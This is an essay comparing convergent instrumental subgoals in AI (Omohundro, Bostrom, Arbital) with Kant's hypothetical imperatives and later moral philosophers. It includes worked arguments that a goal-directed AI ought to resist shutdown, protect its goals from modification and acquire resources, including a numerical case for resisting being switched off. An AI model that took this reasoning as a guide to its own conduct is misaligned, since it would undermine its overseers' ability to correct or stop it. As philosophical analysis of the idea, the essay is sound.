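# Convergent instrumental subgoals as near-universal hypothetical imperatives

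## Conditional and unconditional oughts, and the goals most agents share

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek some of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012. Both wanted to predict how advanced artificial intelligence would behave, but their reasoning applies to anything that pursues a goal. It can also be stated as advice that, whatever your goal, you ought to stay in working order and gather the means to achieve it.

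Immanuel Kant distinguished oughts that depend on a person's goals from oughts that hold whatever those goals are, and he placed moral duties in the second group. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, some oughts in the first group still apply to almost every agent, because they follow from almost any goal. This raises the questions of whether such oughts work in practice like moral commands, and whether they could give agents with different goals reason to accept common limits on how they treat one another.

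### Goals and oughts

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. If a woman wants to see her brother in San Francisco, seeing him is her final goal and buying a plane ticket is an instrumental one. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, uses plane tickets to illustrate the mistake of concluding that passengers have an urge to buy tickets because everyone on a plane has one. Passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there. If the brother moves in next door, the woman loses interest in tickets.

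An imperative is a command to someone who could follow it but might not. A hypothetical imperative applies because the agent has some end that the action is a means to, as in "If you are going to visit your brother, buy a ticket." A categorical imperative applies whatever ends the agent has. Suppose a traveler cannot afford the ticket and thinks of borrowing the money on a promise to repay that she does not intend to keep. Kant held that she must not make that promise, however badly she needs the money and whether or not she cares about her reputation. He also divided imperatives more finely, into rules of skill, counsels of prudence and commands of morality.

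The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that an "end", for Kant, is something a person has chosen and committed to, so a passing desire does not qualify. A person can want pastrami and do nothing about it without being irrational. Kant's readers disagree about what exactly a hypothetical imperative requires. On one reading, the woman ought to either buy the ticket or give up the visit. On the other, once she has settled on the visit, she ought to buy the ticket. On both readings, she need not buy the ticket if she decides to stay at home.

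Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Having a goal in this sense is closer to Kant's commitment to an end than to a passing desire. The definition leaves open whether a machine has anything like a will, but Omohundro's argument requires only a system that selects its actions by their expected results.

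### What almost any agent has reason to seek

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that we cannot count on intelligent agents to share the same final goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent could care only about how many grains of sand there are on the island of Boracay. He thought the thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and act on, because an agent might reason very well about means and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts. If he is right, an observer who knows only that an agent is intelligent cannot assume that it will heed a categorical imperative, but may still be able to predict something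 about the means it will seek.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, had drawn up a list of such means four years earlier. He expected a sufficiently advanced AI system of any design to do the following, unless someone took steps to counteract it:

- improve itself, and to that end build a model of its own workings;
- make its goals explicit as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how desirable it is) and act more and more like the rational agent of economic theory;
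- protect that utility function from modification;
- protect its way of measuring success from corruption, since a chess robot that merely runs up its internal count of wins is not playing chess;
- protect itself from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

These are Omohundro's drives, though versions of the list differ. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) grouped them into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a different four, including creativity, from a 2007 paper of his.

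Bostrom's 2012 list has five entries: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection, and resource acquisition. Goal-content integrity means keeping one's final goals as they are, because an agent is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it still wants it later. Cognitive enhancement is included because better reasoning leads to better decisions. Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. Most of the list matches Omohundro's, but Bostrom has no separate entry for protecting the measure of success, and he gives technology its own entry where Omohundro wrote of efficiency.

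Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that the agent might resist by willpower. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, yet nearly everyone in a modern society has reason to do it, since trouble with the authorities would interfere with most other things they want. Filing a tax return is a good model for convergent instrumental subgoals because hardly anyone wants to do it for its own sake, and a person with unusual ambitions has much the same reason to do it as her neighbours.

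He called an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. This inference from what agents have reason to do to what they will do depends on intelligence, because an agent that is better at working out means to its ends is more likely to notice the reasons it has. Omohundro can therefore use the same reasoning to forecast what agents will do, and it can also support a claim about what they ought to do.

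Arbital's standard is stricter. It covers all the goals that a computer program of moderate length can express (Arbital suggests between 20 and 1,000 bits), except those too unwieldy to compute with. A type of plan is convergent if it includes the best plan for at least 90 per cent of these goals, a figure Arbital describes as arbitrary. In symbols, an agent with utility function *U* picks the plan *π* that maximises *E*[*U* | *π*], the amount of *U* it can expect if it follows *π*. A type of plan *X* is convergent if, for nearly every *U*, the plan picked belongs to *X*.

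Bostrom's standard is easier to meet than Arbital's. Suppose a seller offers the woman with the brother in San Francisco a ticket for $20,000. Buying it would raise her chances of getting there, compared with doing nothing, so it meets Bostrom's standard. But if another seller asks $400, she ought not to pay $20,000. Arbital's standard excludes such cases, in which an action helps with a goal but isn't what the agent ought to do, all things considered.

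### One ought from two goals

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument for self-protection to a goal, a fact and a "should", using a chess player as his example. Bostrom's example of an agent that calculates the digits of pi is useful alongside it because the two goals have so little in common.

| | Chess player | Pi calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal | To play good chess | To calculate as many digits of pi as possible |
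| Fact about the world | If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess | If someone switches it off, it calculates no more digits |
| Ought | It should try to keep anyone from switching it off | It should try to keep anyone from switching it off |

Neither goal mentions survival, and neither agent needs to care about survival for its own sake. The ought doesn't follow from the fact alone either. A machine plays no chess while it is off, but that gives it a reason to stay on only if it is trying to play chess. In both columns, the goal and the fact together lead to the same conclusion.

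Even a small chance of success can justify resisting shutdown, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the calculator has produced a billion digits and adds a million a day, and its owner is about to switch it off for good. If it does nothing, the total stays at a billion. If resisting gives it a one-in-a-hundred chance of running for another year, the expected total rises by 3.65 million digits (a hundredth of 365 million). An agent that cares only about digits, and for which resisting has no downside, should resist. The same reasoning applies to the chess player, with games in place of digits.

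Changing the middle row gives other items on the lists. More resources help a chess player play better, so it should try to get more of them. If someone changed its goal, it would play less chess, so it should resist the change. Omohundro thinks the pattern holds for anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria.

The argument can also fail at the middle row. Omohundro mentions the goal of turning oneself off, which he regards as too perverse to matter for most real systems. If an identical copy of a program would carry on with the digits, switching off the original may not hinder the goal, and Bostrom thought that for software that can be copied, keeping the goal intact could matter more than keeping any particular machine running. Omohundro still expects such a system to protect itself, since it can be surer of its own commitment to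 the goal than of anyone else's. Gallow and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, have pursued wider doubts about how much convergence there is.

### Five tests

A near-universal imperative is a hypothetical imperative that holds for almost every agent because the action it recommends serves almost any end. By definition it is not categorical, since an agent with no ends would have no reason to obey it. It might still serve many of the same functions as a categorical imperative, but each function has to be considered separately, because an ought could serve some and not others.

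*Reach*, the most obvious of them, is whether the ought applies to nearly every agent. Kant's moral law applies to every being with a rational will, however unusual its tastes. "Nearly every" is vaguer, and the answer may depend on whether one counts agents with any goal that could be written down or only agents that exist or that somebody is likely to build.

The woman no longer needs the ticket if she gives up the visit, but dropping one goal may not be enough to *escape* a near-universal imperative. A chess player that switched from chess to calculating digits of pi would still face the same ought. It therefore matters how much an agent would have to give up to escape, and whether it could ever have reason to do so.

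An ought can apply to everyone and still carry little weight. Everybody has some reason to save a minute on the way to work, but few people would push a stranger aside to do it. An ought has *weight* if it overrides the agent's other reasons, as Kant thought duty does. Arbital compares convergent instrumental subgoals to a chess program's protection of its pawns. The program protects them in most positions, so an onlooker might think it was attached to them, but it gives one up as soon as the sacrifice offers the best chance of checkmate. Does an agent have the same sort of reason to stay in existence, or to acquire resources, as the program has to keep a pawn?

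The test of *content* is whether a near-universal imperative directs all agents to bring about one result or directs each to look after itself. If someone shouts "put out the fire" in a crowded theatre, everyone has the same job. If the shout is "save yourself", everyone hears the same words but each person has a different job, and two of them may want the same door. The prospect of common limits depends heavily on which kind of imperative it is. Omohundro expects systems to acquire resources quickly, partly to get them before others can use them.

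The last point of comparison is *stability*, or whether an ought survives a change of circumstances. For Kant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, basic moral requirements keep their force "under any circumstance". Each ought in the table depends on a fact about the world, and such facts can change. Bostrom worried about this in the case of good behaviour. He imagined a pi calculator that cooperates with people because, in its circumstances, cooperation is the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying the human species, he wrote, it would turn on people at once, with its final goal unchanged.

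## Kant on prudence, compared with Omohundro's drives

Kant had already considered an ought that depends on an end and still applies to everybody. He thought that all human beings want to be happy, so advice on how to be happy applies to them all. But he did not count this advice as moral law, and his reasons bear on the oughts that Omohundro and Bostrom derived from almost any goal.

### Rules, counsels and commands

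In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork*, Kant sorted imperatives by the end they serve. Rules of skill tell people how to reach an end that they may or may not have. A doctor needs such rules to cure a patient, and a poisoner needs them to be sure of killing someone. Kant thought the two sets of rules were equally valuable as rules of skill, because each fully achieves its purpose.

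Counsels of prudence concern the means to one's own happiness. They are also hypothetical, but Kant held that we can presuppose their end "with certainty" in every human being, because wanting to be happy is part of what a human being is. According to the notes in a newer translation, *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he strengthened this claim in the 1786 edition by adding that we can know it *a priori* (without relying on experience) and changing "nature" to "essence". He called counsels of prudence assertoric because people really have the end, and rules of skill problematic because their end is merely possible. Commands of morality are categorical, and a person must obey them even against inclination.

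Convergent instrumental goals don't fit neatly into any of these groups. The closest thing to them in the *Groundwork* is Kant's remark that parents, not knowing what ends a child will have later, make sure it learns many things, any of which might turn out to be useful. An observer who knows that an agent is intelligent, but not what it wants, is in much the same position. But the parents teach many skills, each useful for some ends, whereas Bostrom claimed that a few means are useful for nearly all ends. Kant also complained that parents worry so much about skills that they neglect to teach children which ends are worth having.

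### Why prudence only advises

Kant thought that hypothetical imperatives need little explanation, because anyone who wills an end also wills, if she is rational, the indispensable means within her power. Suppose a student wants to bisect a line by a reliable method, and knows from geometry that she must draw two intersecting arcs from its ends. She cannot then fully will the bisection and refuse to draw the arcs.

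Counsels of prudence would work in the same way if happiness were as definite as a bisected line, but nobody can say definitely and consistently what he really wants in wanting to be happy. Happiness is a maximum of well-being, now and in every future condition, and people learn only from experience what contributes to it. Kant raised a doubt about each of four things that people hope will make them happy. These are close to entries on Bostrom's list, so we can check whether the same doubts apply to an agent with an exact goal, such as the pi calculator.

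| What a person may want | Kant's doubt | Nearest convergent goal | Does the doubt apply to the pi calculator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riches | They may bring anxiety, envy and snares | Resource acquisition | In part, since rivals may attack it for its hardware |
| Knowledge | It may reveal unavoidable evils or create new wants | Cognitive enhancement | No, since bad news costs it no digits |
| Long life | It may be a long misery | Self-preservation | No, since an extra year never lowers the total |
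| Health | It may allow excesses that illness would have prevented | Self-preservation | No, since nothing tempts it away from calculating |

Kant's examples don't fully match Omohundro's drives, because they include nothing like goal-content integrity. A person whose idea of happiness changes hasn't obviously lost anything, whereas a machine built to calculate pi would produce fewer digits if its goal changed to playing chess.

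Most of the doubts disappear because the calculator doesn't have to find out what it wants. The doubt about riches partly remains because Kant also thought that foreseeing all the consequences of an action would require omniscience, and an exact goal doesn't remove that difficulty. Suppose the calculator could double its future output by seizing a second machine, but with probability *p* the owner would notice and switch the calculator off at once. Its expected output, as a multiple of what it would otherwise produce, is 2(1 − *p*), so seizing the machine raises expected output only if *p* is below one half.

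Kant concluded that prudence yields only counsels, not strict commands. These counsels, for example about diet, frugality, courtesy and reserve, promote well-being on average. Omohundro's agents do not need certainty, since they take whatever action is most likely to achieve the goal. The calculator therefore has one strict imperative, which is to take the action with the highest expected number of digits. "Acquire resources" is still a counsel in Kant's sense, good on average but wrong whenever *p* is too high. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew can easily explain to friends why a chess robot should protect itself. The general reasoning is simple, but working out what the robot should do in a particular situation may be very hard.

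Kant later distinguished prudence from skill by whether the agent already knows its end. *The Error in the Groundwork* (Bacin 2019) traces this change through an introduction that Kant wrote for the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* but left unpublished. There Kant explained that rules of skill presuppose a known end, while prudence also requires determining what its end, happiness, consists in. In the introduction he did publish, he dropped the contrast and counted even the general doctrine of happiness among the rules of skill. Bacin argues that prudence thereby splits into two tasks, settling one's ends and finding the means to them. The pi calculator has only the second task, so on Kant's later classification its oughts are rules of skill, however many other agents share them.

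### Why agreement would not make a law

An exact goal removes much of the uncertainty that led Kant to call prudence mere advice. His *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) gives another argument, which does not rely on uncertainty. Even if all finite rational beings agreed completely about what gives them pleasure and pain, and about how to get the one and avoid the other, Kant wrote that their unanimity "would be only contingent". A law, in his sense, holds for every rational being because reason requires it, whereas we could learn of this agreement only by observation, and it might later end.

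Kant said that he would rather give up practical laws altogether, and keep only counsels for serving our desires, than call a widespread taste a law. He had already allowed, in the preface to *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, that a precept resting on experience may be "in certain respects universal", but denied that it could ever be a moral law. By this standard, a precept that recommends an action for serving our goals is not a moral law, whether the action serves 90 per cent of goals, as Arbital requires, or all of them.

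One could object that convergence is more than a coincidence of tastes, since Omohundro derived it from what it is to have a goal. Kant could accept this and still deny that the result is a law. He thought that the step from an end to its indispensable means is a matter of logic but yields only hypothetical imperatives, because logic does not supply the end. Omohundro's argument also depends on a fact that logic does not supply, which is that someone can switch the chess robot off. If nobody could, the robot would have no reason to prevent it.

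The *Critique* also contains a case that resembles resource acquisition. A man whose rule is to increase his fortune by every safe means is holding a deposit, and the owner has died without leaving any record of it. Kant thought that a law allowing everyone to deny a deposit nobody can prove would destroy itself, because there would be no more deposits. But the man will not put an end to deposits by keeping this one. If he cares only about his fortune, Kant's test gives him no reason to hand the money over, since he would first have to care whether his rule could be a law.

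Kant was surprised that intelligent men had proposed the desire for happiness as a universal practical law on the ground that everyone has it. He thought that a universal law of nature makes everything harmonious, but that this practical law would have the opposite effect. His example is a pledge that Francis I of France supposedly made about his rival, the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." Both rulers wanted Milan, but each wanted it for himself, so neither could have his wish unless the other went without. Kant compared their harmony to that of a married couple in a satirical poem, who are bent on ruin and always want the same thing.

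If there is only one data centre, the chess player and the pi calculator are in the same position as the two rulers. Each ought to acquire it, for the same reason, but only one can. Kant accepted that such wishes do not always conflict, because one person's welfare may happen to fit with another's, but he denied that anyone could turn this chance agreement into a universal rule. He held that even the duty to promote other people's happiness comes from the form of a universal law and does not depend on everyone wanting it.

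### Where prudence and the drives part

Kant's account of prudence starts from one end that everybody has, to which the means are many and uncertain. Omohundro and Bostrom start from many possible ends and arrive at a few means that serve most of them. This difference affects what each kind of ought can require of an agent. Kant described prudence as the ability to combine all of one's purposes for one's own lasting benefit, so it can give a man who is ruining his health at the chessboard a reason to play less. A translator's note in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* suggests that Kant may have meant prudence to override rules of skill whenever they conflict. A chess robot's reason to protect itself cannot override its goal of playing chess in this way, because the reason derives from that goal.

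Kant also recognised a lesser, worldly kind of prudence, the ability to influence people and use them for one's own purposes. This looks more like something on Omohundro's list. Kant thought it valuable only so far as it served a person's lasting advantage. He wrote that a man who had it without the other kind was clever and cunning, but on the whole imprudent.

The two claims also differ in what would refute them. Kant claimed a natural necessity, so a single human being who did not want happiness would refute him. Omohundro's claim allows exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and another that destroys itself so that a more capable AI with the same goals can take control. Because it allows exceptions, the claim tells us less about any particular agent. Kant could be sure that any human wanted to be happy, but if we know only that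 a machine has some goal, we can be no surer that it has reason to acquire resources than we are that its goal is an ordinary one.

Kant's advice about means has similar exceptions. He agreed that a young man should work hard and save to avoid being poor in old age. But the man may expect money from elsewhere, not expect to grow old, or think he could manage on little, and Kant thought we must leave this to him. Similarly, a machine could have a guaranteed supply of electricity, a task that ends tomorrow, or a goal that takes little to achieve.

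Kant thought it out of place to tell a perfectly good will that it ought to do anything, because imperatives are for those who might not comply. Omohundro's drives, by contrast, are predictions. If a chess robot lets an engineer unplug it, and nothing has counteracted its drive, Omohundro's prediction was wrong, though it may still be true that the robot ought to have resisted. A flawless pi calculator would resemble Kant's perfectly good will in that it would take the best means to its goal without being told to. Omohundro's "should" works as advice only for agents that reason imperfectly, as all actual agents do.

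Kant's readers disagree about whether anything could be subject only to hypothetical imperatives. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard traces hypothetical and categorical imperatives to the same source, a rational agent's capacity to give itself laws. On her view, a gangster who resolves to kill somebody commits himself to more than finding the means. In willing anything, he wills it as a law for everyone, so he would have to abandon the murder. Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, objects that Korsgaard conflates two forms of reasoning that Kant distinguished. For Kong, hypothetical imperatives are subject to standards of accurate knowledge and practical effectiveness, which do not depend on morality.

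Kong's reading fits better with Kant's remark about the doctor and the poisoner. The idea of near-universal hypothetical imperatives also depends on it, because if Korsgaard is right, any agent that ought to preserve itself for the sake of its goal is already subject to the moral law. A pi calculator that cannot give itself laws would then have tendencies, but there would be nothing it ought to do.

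### An Aristotelian alternative

Aristotle used the term "hypothetical necessity" for what is required if an end is to be achieved. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams in a certain arrangement. Wood has no tendency of its own to become a bed, but if a carpenter is to make one, the frame has to be stable and roughly horizontal. Although its name resembles Kant's "hypothetical imperative", hypothetical necessity explains why things have the parts they have, and it doesn't require those things to have a will.

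Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies this to AI systems, treating them as artefacts whose ends come from the people who design, train and use them. If training rewards a system for planning far ahead and its users then deploy it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary to the system's end even though nobody asked for it, much as a stable frame is necessary to a bed.

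Fourie adds that some behaviour of this kind may arise by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market to buy vegetables and happens to meet a debtor, who repays him. Similarly, training data, a user's request and the surrounding infrastructure may combine to produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of an instrumental goal, though the system's end did not require it. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of behaviour might look the same to an observer, but only behaviour that the end requires is evidence for instrumental convergence. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as normal features of complex artefacts rather than expect to eliminate them like software bugs.

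In one way, this account suits Omohundro's drives better than Kant's does, because we can use it to explain what a machine does without first deciding whether the machine has a will. But a machine that fails to meet a requirement has not disobeyed anything, just as a bed with a wobbly frame has not. Because the account gives machines requirements but no reasons, we cannot use it to determine whether they have reason to accept limits on how they treat one another.

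"Necessary" is also a strong word for many of the drives. A house needs some structure to hold it up, but a pi calculator without a second machine still works, though it produces fewer digits. Kant's principle is likewise limited to indispensable means. And if resource acquisition is necessary only given a certain end and setting, people may be able to eliminate it by changing either. Fourie himself suggests shortening the period over which systems plan, which would put them in the position of Kant's young man who does not expect to grow old. Fourie's case against elimination is therefore more convincing for systems that have to plan far ahead.

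Fourie also points out that a system may have different ends imposed on it by its training, its deployment, the institution that runs it and its users, and that these ends can conflict. The pi calculator has an exact goal because Bostrom gave it one. A system with several conflicting ends may be closer to Kant's human being, who wants to be happy but cannot say what that involves.

### Kant's argument and the five tests

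Kant's argument shows that an ought resting on a changeable fact fails the strict test of stability, because it can't hold in all circumstances. Kant imagined someone recommending a steward as a prudent and energetic man of good taste, who even helps the needy, but who would use other people's money as his own whenever he could do so safely. Such a man might keep honest accounts for years. Bostrom's cooperative pi calculator is no more reliable than the steward, because its cooperation also depends on circumstances that can change.

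The Milan example settles part of the test of content. Two agents under the same near-universal imperative do not necessarily have the same aim, so they need some other reason to accept common limits. Kant held that we can escape any precept of this sort by giving up the purpose behind it, but he did not discuss how great the sacrifice might be.

Kant supposes complete agreement among agents for the sake of argument, so his argument leaves open how many of them actually have reason to preserve themselves or acquire resources.

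Kant says more about how much self-interest weighs, mainly in comparison with duty. In his example, a man who claims that his lust is irresistible would surely control it if he were going to be hanged straight afterwards. If his sovereign ordered him to bear false witness against an honourable man, on pain of the same death, he might not promise to refuse, but Kant thought he would have to admit that he could. So the love of life can outweigh a strong desire, and duty can outweigh the love of life. If an agent recognises no duties, only the comparison with desire applies to it, and one example about a human being is weak evidence of how such an agent would choose.

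Kant left these matters open because he was asking what makes an ought a moral law, and people can do the same thing on different grounds. He admitted that when someone keeps a promise, we can never be certain that fear of disgrace played no part. But in the preface to *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he claimed that a ground that isn't moral will produce lawful actions "now and then" and unlawful ones more often. How often each happens does not follow from his account of what a moral law is. It depends on how often an agent can gain by lying or stealing and how likely others are to catch it. Kant thought elsewhere that even a nation of devils could live under laws if they were intelligent.

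## The view that a reason nearly everyone has is binding enough

Kant thought that an ought that depends on a goal is the wrong kind for morality, however many people share the goal. One can accept this classification and still doubt that it matters much. People mainly want a moral ought to be one that nobody can escape by saying "I don't care about that." If a person would face the same ought whatever other goal she adopted, learning that it was only hypothetical would hardly help her escape it.

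The view also needs fewer assumptions than Kant's. Hardly anyone denies that people have goals, or that a goal can give a person a reason to act. If such reasons are binding enough, there is no need to explain how an ought could have authority regardless of what anyone wants, which philosophers have found hard to do.

### Injury and injustice

The philosopher Philippa Foot tried to base morality on such reasons in her paper "Moral Beliefs" (1958–59). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains, she started from physical injury. Everyone has reason to avoid damage to their hands or eyes, because people need them for almost anything they might do. A soldier might be glad of a wound that gets him sent home, but he would rather go home unhurt, so he still has a reason to avoid injury even if getting home outweighs it.

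Foot argued that people need the virtues in the same way. Hardly anybody pursues their aims alone, and other people can always help or interfere. Each person therefore benefits from practices such as keeping promises and treating one another with respect. Because this is true whatever a person wants at the moment, Foot concluded that everyone has reason to become just, as well as brave, temperate and prudent.

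Her argument, made half a century before Bostrom's, has the same structure, but it relies on facts about human beings that may not hold for other agents. In discussing her work, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve explains that courage exists because people may have to resist giving in to their fears. A pi calculator that fears nothing has no use for courage, and it has a use for justice only if it depends on others who would stop helping it if it cheated.

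Justice is a difficult case even among human beings. Someone may agree that being just generally benefits him and then face what Foot called a tight corner, where he would die if he acted justly. Foot answered that we should ask whether it is rational to have a just disposition, not whether each just act benefits the person. The comparison with limbs is weakest here, because a person can be honest on most days and lie when the stakes are high and nobody will find out, whereas nobody can be without a hand only on the day it is a nuisance. If that disposition is available, it would seem to serve him better than constant honesty. Kant's steward, who used other people's money whenever he could do so safely, had a disposition of this kind.

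### Why Foot changed her mind

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot gave up the claim that everyone has reason to be moral. In a footnote, she also withdrew her earlier insistence that virtue must benefit the person who has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot*, she later wrote that her early view had failed in the case of justice, because a just person must be ready to go against her own interests.

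Her new argument begins with how people use the word "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, and then learn that he isn't going home after all, we have to take back what we said. But a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take it back on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation there. Similarly, the rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person still applies to someone indifferent to etiquette. These rules apply to people whatever they want, so they are categorical in form. Yet a man who thinks them nonsense may be right that he has no reason to follow them.

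Moral rules have the same form, and Foot could not find anything else about them that would give a reason to someone who didn't care. A man who rejects morality, she wrote, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency." She thought that acting irrationally means defeating one's own purposes, which a villain need not do. She suspected that people who call morality inescapable are reporting a feeling produced by strict moral teaching, which they could have even if morality were not inescapable.

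A year earlier, Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* had put the point as a dilemma for her opponents. Either anyone can create reasons for acting by making up silly rules and stating them with a "should", or a "should" that ignores people's desires does not always give them a reason. If the first is absurd, her opponents need to explain why the moral "should" does give people a reason.

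Foot aimed this argument at Kant's followers, but it also helps the view that near-universal reasons are binding enough. A rule can be called "inescapable" because it still applies to people who don't care about it, or because people can't avoid having a reason to follow it. The smoking-room rule is inescapable only in the first sense. A near-universal imperative isn't inescapable in that sense, since we would have to withdraw it if the action served none of the agent's goals, but the agent has a reason to act as long as the action serves one of them. For predicting how agents will behave, that reason matters more than whether the imperative would still apply without it.

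According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot still thought after her change of mind that everyone has reason to look after their own interests, whether they want to or not. So she kept the near-universal reason to avoid injury but gave up the inference from it to a reason to be just.

Foot replaced that step with aims that some people already have. People can care about suffering or liberty and may fight for these things as "volunteers banded together". She reminded readers who found this too fragile that, during the siege of Leningrad, the citizens relied on nothing firmer than one another's devotion to the city. Krishna (2020) records in *Volunteers and Conscripts* that Foot eventually abandoned this position too.

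The volunteers need a shared cause, which makes them a poor model for agents with different final goals. In her 1971 paper Foot observed that people with a common aim, such as preventing a war or robbing a bank, tell each other what they should do. If a shopkeeper's business is in their way, they say that they should try to get him to move, not that he should move. Like the robbers and the shopkeeper, the chess player and the pi calculator have no stake in each other's goals. If they have reason to accept a common limit, each must have it for the sake of its own goal.

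### True beliefs as a means to anything

Norms of belief may be a better case than justice. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued in 1993 that they bind anyone who has any goals. An agent with a goal has to work out which actions would achieve it, and false beliefs make it likely to choose the wrong ones. So whatever the agent wants, it ought to form its beliefs in ways that tend to reach the truth, and this norm needs no source other than the agent's goals.

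Kornblith's ought resembles Bostrom's subgoal of cognitive enhancement, and it applies to some agents that have no reason to preserve themselves. For example, a machine whose only goal is to switch itself off has no reason to stay in existence, but it still needs to know where its switch is to do that.

Thomas Kelly replied in 2003 that evidence gives people reasons to believe things even about matters on which they have no goal. Suppose a man on a train overhears a stranger saying that her cousin has moved to Leeds. He doesn't care where the cousin lives, and nothing he will ever do depends on it. If he still believes that the cousin hasn't moved, he is making a mistake even though he isn't frustrating any goal, and it seems to be the same mistake he would make by ignoring evidence about his own train.

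A defender of Kornblith could say that the man's goals support a general habit of believing what the evidence supports, since he can't tell in advance which facts he will need. Foot defended justice in much the same way, and this defense has the same kind of trouble when someone can tell that a particular fact will never matter. So Kelly is probably right that goals don't account for all of evidence's authority. But he is objecting to Kornblith's explanation of that authority. If he is correct, agents have a goal-independent reason to respect evidence, and nearly all of them have Kornblith's reason too.

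### Ronnie, Bradley and Katie

The fullest attempt to derive universal reasons from individual desires is Mark Schroeder's book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). It starts with an example in which Ronnie likes dancing, Bradley can't stand it, and there will be dancing at a party tonight. That fact about the party is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the difference in what they like appears to explain why. In *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010), Schroeder defines the Humean theory, named after the philosopher David Hume, as the view that all reasons have the same sort of explanation as Ronnie's.

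Some reasons don't seem to depend on what anyone likes, which is a difficulty for Humeans. If Katie needs help, that looks like a reason for anybody to help her. Humeans before Schroeder had mostly responded by giving something up. J. L. Mackie concluded that nothing is wrong, and Gilbert Harman that wrongness is relative to the people who have the relevant reasons. Foot, in 1972, separated wrongness from reasons. Schroeder wanted to avoid these conclusions by showing that desires could give everyone a reason to help Katie. He called such reasons agent-neutral, meaning that every possible agent has them.

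One way to do this would be to find a single desire that every agent must have, and Korsgaard's appeal to what willing involves is a distant relation of that approach. Schroeder instead made it very easy for a desire to give someone a reason. Evers (2009), in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*, quotes his definitions, which come to this:

- A fact *R* is a reason for an agent to do *A* if there is some outcome *p* that the agent desires, and *R* is part of the explanation of why doing *A* promotes *p*.
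- Doing *A* promotes *p* if it makes *p* more likely than it would be if the agent did nothing. In symbols, Pr(*p* | *A*) > Pr(*p* | the agent does nothing).

On this account, Ronnie's reason to go is the dancing. His liking for dancing is a background condition. It explains why the dancing is a reason for him, but he needn't think about it when deciding to go. The account also sets no minimum for how much more likely *p* must become, so an action can promote a desire by raising the chance of satisfying it from 50 per cent to 50.001 per cent.

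Because it takes so little to promote a desire, several desires can explain the same reason. In Schroeder's example, Susan wants coffee and also wants to discuss an idea with other philosophers. There is coffee in the lounge, and philosophers gather where there is coffee. Each desire explains why the coffee is a reason for her to go there, so she would still have that reason if she lost only one of them. If any desire at all would explain a reason, an agent could lose any particular desire and keep the reason as long as it had another. Only an agent without desires could lack the reason, and Schroeder doubts that anything without desires would be an agent.

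Kornblith's most developed case concerns belief. Suppose Mary wants new shoes. If she is wrong about some proposition, however remote, that error might lead to others, and eventually to one that gets in the way of her buying the shoes. So Mary has a reason to believe any given proposition only if it is true, and anyone with any other desire has the same reason. This gives Kornblith a possible answer to Kelly, since it implies that any subject, however remote, could affect whether someone gets what they want.

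### A comfortable journey to work

Gregory (2011), in *Slaves of the Passions?*, a critical discussion of the book, gives an example of how a trivial desire might produce a moral reason. Gregory wants to get to work in comfort today. It may rain, and a friend with a car might offer him a lift, so every friend he has improves his chances. A murderer would find it much harder to make friends, so his desire for a comfortable journey gives him a reason not to murder anyone.

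Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of rain is 30 per cent. A man who walks to work is comfortable if it stays dry. If it rains, he is comfortable only if his one friend gives him a lift, which happens one time in ten. His chance of a comfortable journey is 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.1), or 73 per cent. If he commits a murder and loses his friend but stays out of prison, that chance falls to 70 per cent.

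Suppose he then stops caring about comfort and instead wants a chess partner or someone to feed his cat. A friend would be useful for either, so he still has the reason. A hermit who wants only to be left alone has no use for friends, but a murder would bring the police to his door. The man could replace one desire after another and still have the reason, as long as other people could help or hinder him in satisfying each new desire.

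Even this favourable example doesn't quite fit the definition of promotion. A man who commits no murder this morning is, as far as murder goes, doing nothing. His chance of a comfortable journey is therefore 73 per cent whether he refrains or does nothing, so by the definition refraining doesn't promote a comfortable journey. Schroeder could repair this by saying that there is a reason against any act that lowers the chance, but the problem with the baseline is more general.

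### Too few reasons or too many

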